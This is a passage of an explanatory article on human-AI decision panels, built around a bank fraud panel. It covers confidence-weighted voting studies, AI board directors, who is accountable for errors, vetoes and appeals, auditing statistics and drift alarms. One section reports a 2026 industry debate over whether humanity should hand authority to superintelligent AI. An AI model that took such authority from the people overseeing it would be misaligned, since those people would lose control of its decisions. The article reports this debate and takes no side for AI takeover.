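Authority can also move from case to case. In an experiment by Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues, in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, a person and an AI each chose how many resources to send to cities in a simulated pandemic, and the team used whichever choice was made with more confidence. The 20 participants chose optimally about 60% of the time, the AI about 65%, and the teams about 80%.

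That is a large gain, but part of it comes from how the researchers set the AI's confidence. Their formula added 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, whenever the AI's choice was the best one. This made the AI more confident when it was right, but it relied on the answer key, which no real fraud detector has.

A second experiment, also with 20 people, included an AI that imitated human choices and confidence. Participants trusted it more than the original AI (a median of 75% against 65%), but teams with it did worse than teams with the original AI, and worse than the imitating AI would have done alone. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions (2025)* tested the same rule with 100 people who judged delays in a robot's controls. Joint answers were more accurate, but the gain depended on how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, and a poorly calibrated AI made the team worse.

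Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's. Nijjar and colleagues found that people gradually became more confident when their AI overstated its confidence, although their choices were no better. This is another reason to collect people's confidence ratings before they see the AI's.

### Who answers for errors

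Company boards offer a few examples of AI with formal authority. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Lloyds Banking Group uses an AI agent to plan agendas and analyse issues before meetings, and that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI called SKAI a voting seat on its board last year. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

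The fund's chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, but that doesn't show whether it voted well. Much of a board's work is choosing between aims, such as jobs and dividends, and even its predictions can take years to check. So a board, unlike the fraud panel, usually can't justify an AI's vote with a record of accuracy.

Some legal scholars are open to giving AI a role in board decisions. Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, praises work by Zhaoyi Li suggesting that an AI agent could serve effectively in a decision-making role like a director's. But Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers board meetings, told Birchall that nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law. Pippa Begg, who runs a company that sells AI software to boards, called a formal legal vote for AI "a dangerous leap". The warning is more persuasive because Begg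 has a commercial interest in boards using more AI.

Whatever role the AI has, the bank needs to name people who answer for its errors before the panel starts work. Responsibility should follow the power to prevent the mistake:

- Ruth and Omar answer for how carefully they cast their own votes.
- The manager who sets the weights answers for letting the AI outvote both of them.
- The vendor answers for false claims about the system and for changes it failed to announce.
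- The bank answers to the customer in every case, since the customer has no way of knowing which of the others was at fault.

### When AI teammates outvote a person

Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when AI systems have the same voting power as a person. According to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025), 175 engineering students each worked with two AI teammates, Alex and Taylor, on 30 bridge-design trials. In each trial, each member proposed a change to the bridge, and then all three voted independently. The team made the change that won a majority and saw whether it had helped. The researchers varied how well the AIs performed and whether they agreed with the student or outvoted them.

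Students didn't react strongly to losing a vote if the team's choice turned out well, but they saw the result of each vote straight away. On the panel, Omar might wait weeks to learn that the AI was right to overrule him, and he could spend those weeks thinking it was wrong.

The students' confidence in themselves didn't consistently track whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own. Psychology Today reports that it rose when poorly performing AIs outvoted them. Some of that rise may be reasonable, since a student who loses to a bad proposal has learned something about the AIs. But the rise is weak evidence that the student's own proposal was good, and a bank that weights votes by stated confidence would give such a student more power.

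In other research with bridge designs, Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* reports instead that people often blame themselves for an AI's poor performance. This affects their confidence and can lead them to rely on bad guidance. It may be because people choose whether to accept advice, so a bad result feels like their own mistake, while someone who has lost a vote can blame the winners. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

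In Hu and colleagues' study, a single poor AI was enough to make teams perform significantly worse. This can happen when every vote counts equally. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and works with two AIs that are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 86.4% of the time. If one of the AIs is no better than a coin toss, the majority is right only 75% of the time, which is less often than the good AI alone. Giving the bad AI a log-odds weight of zero would prevent the damage, but the team can only do this if it has a record showing that the AI is bad.

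The experiment can't show how Ruth and Omar would react, because each student was the only person on a team with two AIs. Anyone outvoted on the bank's panel has lost to at least one colleague, unless the AI's vote has enough weight to win alone. The students also had no job or customers at stake.

### Limiting an AI that would decide every case

Once the AI is more than 81.25% accurate, weighting votes by log-odds means the AI decides every transfer. The bank may not want that, even if this rule is the most accurate. The bank could cap the AI's weight, give people a veto or let customers appeal.

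The table compares these limits for an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming people use a veto whenever their own vote differs from the AI's.

| Rule | Accuracy | Share of frauds missed | Share of honest transfers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Ruth and Omar can overrule the AI together | 85.1% | 15% | 15% |
| At least one person must agree before the bank blocks a transfer | 87.6% | 19% | 5% |
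| Both people must agree before the bank blocks a transfer | 70% | 59% | 1% |

Capping the AI's weight below Ruth's and Omar's combined has the same effect as the second rule, since both amount to a simple majority. It lowers accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Requiring one person to agree before a transfer is blocked lowers accuracy by only 2.4 points and halves the false alarms, but it almost doubles the missed frauds. If only 10% of transfers were fraudulent, that rule would raise accuracy from 90% to about 93%, because most of the AI's mistakes would then be false alarms.

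As the last row shows, the bank would miss more than half of all frauds if either person could veto a block, even though that rule sounds cautious.

A veto helps most when people use it rarely. If Ruth overruled this AI every time she disagreed with it, she would be right only 21% of the time. If she vetoed only when she knew something the AI didn't, such as what a supplier had just told her on the phone, she might be right in most cases. The bank should ask for a reason with every veto and later count how many vetoes were correct. When missed frauds and false alarms are equally costly, vetoes help if more than half of them are right.

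Appeals let customers correct some of the AI's mistakes while the AI still makes the initial decision. Suppose the AI decides 1,000 transfers, half of them fraudulent. It wrongly blocks 50 honest transfers and correctly blocks 450 frauds. Forty of the honest customers appeal, and so do 45 fraudsters. If a fresh investigator is right 90% of the time, the appeals release 36 honest transfers and four or five fraudulent ones. They raise overall accuracy from 90% to about 93% and require 85 extra investigations.

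The panel's gain in accuracy would disappear if fraudsters appealed as often as honest customers, because the investigator would then release as many frauds as honest transfers. Appeals also don't catch frauds that the AI let through.

The bank might want a cap in case the AI gets worse. Suppose the AI's accuracy suddenly fell from 90% to 60%. A capped panel would be right 71.9% of the time, 11.9 points better than the AI alone. But the cap lowers accuracy by 4.9 points when the AI is working well, so it raises average accuracy only if the AI is in its bad state more than about 29% of the time. The bank would lose less accuracy by spotting the fall quickly and lowering the AI's weight then.

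A better reason for a limit is that people may stop trying if their votes never matter. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* found that people's performance could stop improving when an AI teammate took more influence over shared resources, while an AI that reduced its influence could encourage them to improve. The study was about shared resources, not votes, but the panel faces a similar risk. If Ruth and Omar began guessing, removing the AI's extra weight in an emergency would leave a panel with only one useful member out of three.

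The bank could avoid much of this by deciding a random 10% of transfers by simple majority, without telling reviewers which ones. Their votes would then count often enough to be worth casting carefully, and the results would be about half a percentage point worse.

### The November 2026 argument over handing decisions to AI

Leaders of AI companies recently argued about the same question on a much larger scale. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters argue, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should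 drive much less.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also argued that people should keep control of the future, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives this as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball said in a Harvard lecture that many in the industry expect AI to take over such decisions because it seems inevitable, though they don't necessarily think it is good.

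Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the view Axios had associated with him. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. Mills (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's earlier writing that he supports a handover.

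The two sides may disagree more about society than about the fraud panel. The argument from self-driving cars is about accuracy, so it supports letting an AI with a good enough record decide whether transfers are fraudulent, but not letting it decide how much harm to honest customers is acceptable. The argument also depends on statistics on the AI's accuracy, which the bank has to collect itself.

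### Auditing the panel

An audit should tell the bank whether the panel is better than the simpler arrangements it could use instead. It can follow these steps:

1. Store every member's vote before anyone sees another's, along with the AI's version, the type of transfer, the final verdict and any veto.
2. Investigate every blocked transfer and a random sample of the approved ones.
3. Use the stored votes to work out what the verdicts would have been under a simple majority, under the current weights, and with each member deciding alone.
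4. Compare the panel's actual accuracy with the accuracy of its best member, the AI alone and a simple majority.
5. Calculate the margin of error for each comparison before changing anything.

If investigators check a larger share of blocked transfers than approved ones, the accuracy estimate has to correct for the difference. Suppose the panel blocks 500 transfers and approves 500. Investigators check all the blocked ones and find 50 mistakes, then check 50 of the approved ones and find ten missed frauds. Each approved transfer in the sample represents ten, so the estimate is 50 plus 100, or 150 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, which is 85% accuracy. Counting only the checked cases would give 60 mistakes in 550, or 89% accuracy, which is too high.

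The third step takes almost no effort, because the bank can try any voting rule on votes it already has. But the bank can't fully predict a new rule's effects this way, because Ruth might read less carefully if she learned that her vote had less weight.

In the fourth step, the bank should choose the best member using results from before the audit period. Picking the top scorer from the audit period itself would partly reward luck, as it does in vendors' trials.

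The fifth step often shows that the bank doesn't have enough data. For a member or a panel with accuracy p on n decisions, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Decisions with known outcomes | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1.1 points |

If the AI gets 40 of 50 transfers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, so the bank couldn't tell whether to give it an ordinary vote or let it decide everything. Even 1,000 decisions leave a range of 77.5% to 82.5%, which includes the 81.25% switch point. But by then the choice hardly matters, because if the AI's accuracy were 82.5%, keeping a simple majority would lower the team's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

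(The formula assumes that cases are separate and that the bank samples them all at the same rate. If one gang sends 30 nearly identical transfers, the panel may get all of them right or all of them wrong, so 30 cases tell the bank little more than one. Checking only a tenth of the approved transfers also widens the margin.)

Comparing two rules on the same transfers is more precise than comparing two separate scores, because only the transfers where the rules give different verdicts matter. If the AI is right 90% of the time, its verdict differs from a simple majority's on about 140 of 1,000 transfers. The AI is right on about 95 of those and the majority on about 45. The gap is 4.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.3, so the bank can be fairly confident that the AI alone is better.

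If the AI is right 80% of the time, the majority is better by only 0.7 points, but a check of 1,000 transfers has a margin of error of 2.6 points. The bank would need about 14,000 transfers to reduce that margin to 0.7 points, so it would do better to choose between the two on other grounds, such as whether it wants a person behind every verdict.

### When the model changes

All these figures describe one version of the AI. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the new version may be better on invoices, worse on transfers and wrong on different cases. The bank should then start a new record, including new counts of how often the AI and Ruth are wrong together.

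The new version can start from the average record of earlier ones, as any new AI would. The bank can also run it on recent transfers with known outcomes, as long as the vendor couldn't have used them in training. That could provide 1,000 test results in a day.

The bank also needs an alarm, because vendors may change the AI and fraudsters may change their tactics without notice. If the AI has been right 90% of the time, the bank could check each batch of 50 decisions and investigate when 11 or more are wrong. With accuracy still at 90%, that would happen by chance in less than 1% of batches. If accuracy had fallen to 60%, the alarm would almost certainly go off in the first batch. If it had fallen only to 80%, the alarm would go off in about 42% of batches, so a small decline could take several batches to notice.

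### Common failures

| What has gone wrong | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has become less accurate | Mistakes in a batch of 50 exceed the alarm level | Return it to an ordinary vote and test it again |
| One member is too weak for an equal vote | The panel does worse than its best member | Lower that member's weight, or limit their vote to cases they judge well |
| People copy the AI | Agreement with the AI falls once the bank hides its answer until everyone has voted | Keep the answer hidden |
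| Members rely on the same faulty evidence | They are wrong together more often than chance predicts, even when they vote separately | Give them different sources |
| Reviewers have stopped reading carefully | Their own accuracy falls and their answers get faster | Reduce their workload, or make their votes count more often |
| Vetoes do more harm than good | Fewer than half prove right | Allow a veto only when someone has a new fact |
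| A confident member wins too often | Answers given at 95% confidence are right much less often than that | Use that member's past accuracy at each level of confidence |
| The panel treats a value question as factual | Nobody can name a result that would show the verdict to be wrong | Let the people with standing decide |
| Nobody takes responsibility for a bad verdict | Customers' complaints pass from one person to another | Name someone who must answer and who has the power to change the verdict |

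Several of these can happen at once, and fixing the wrong one can make things worse. For example, if the panel does worse than the AI alone, Ruth and Omar may simply be less accurate than the AI, in which case the bank should give the AI's vote more weight. But if they are doing badly because they have too many payments to read, giving the AI more weight would leave them even less reason to read carefully, so the bank should cut their workload first.
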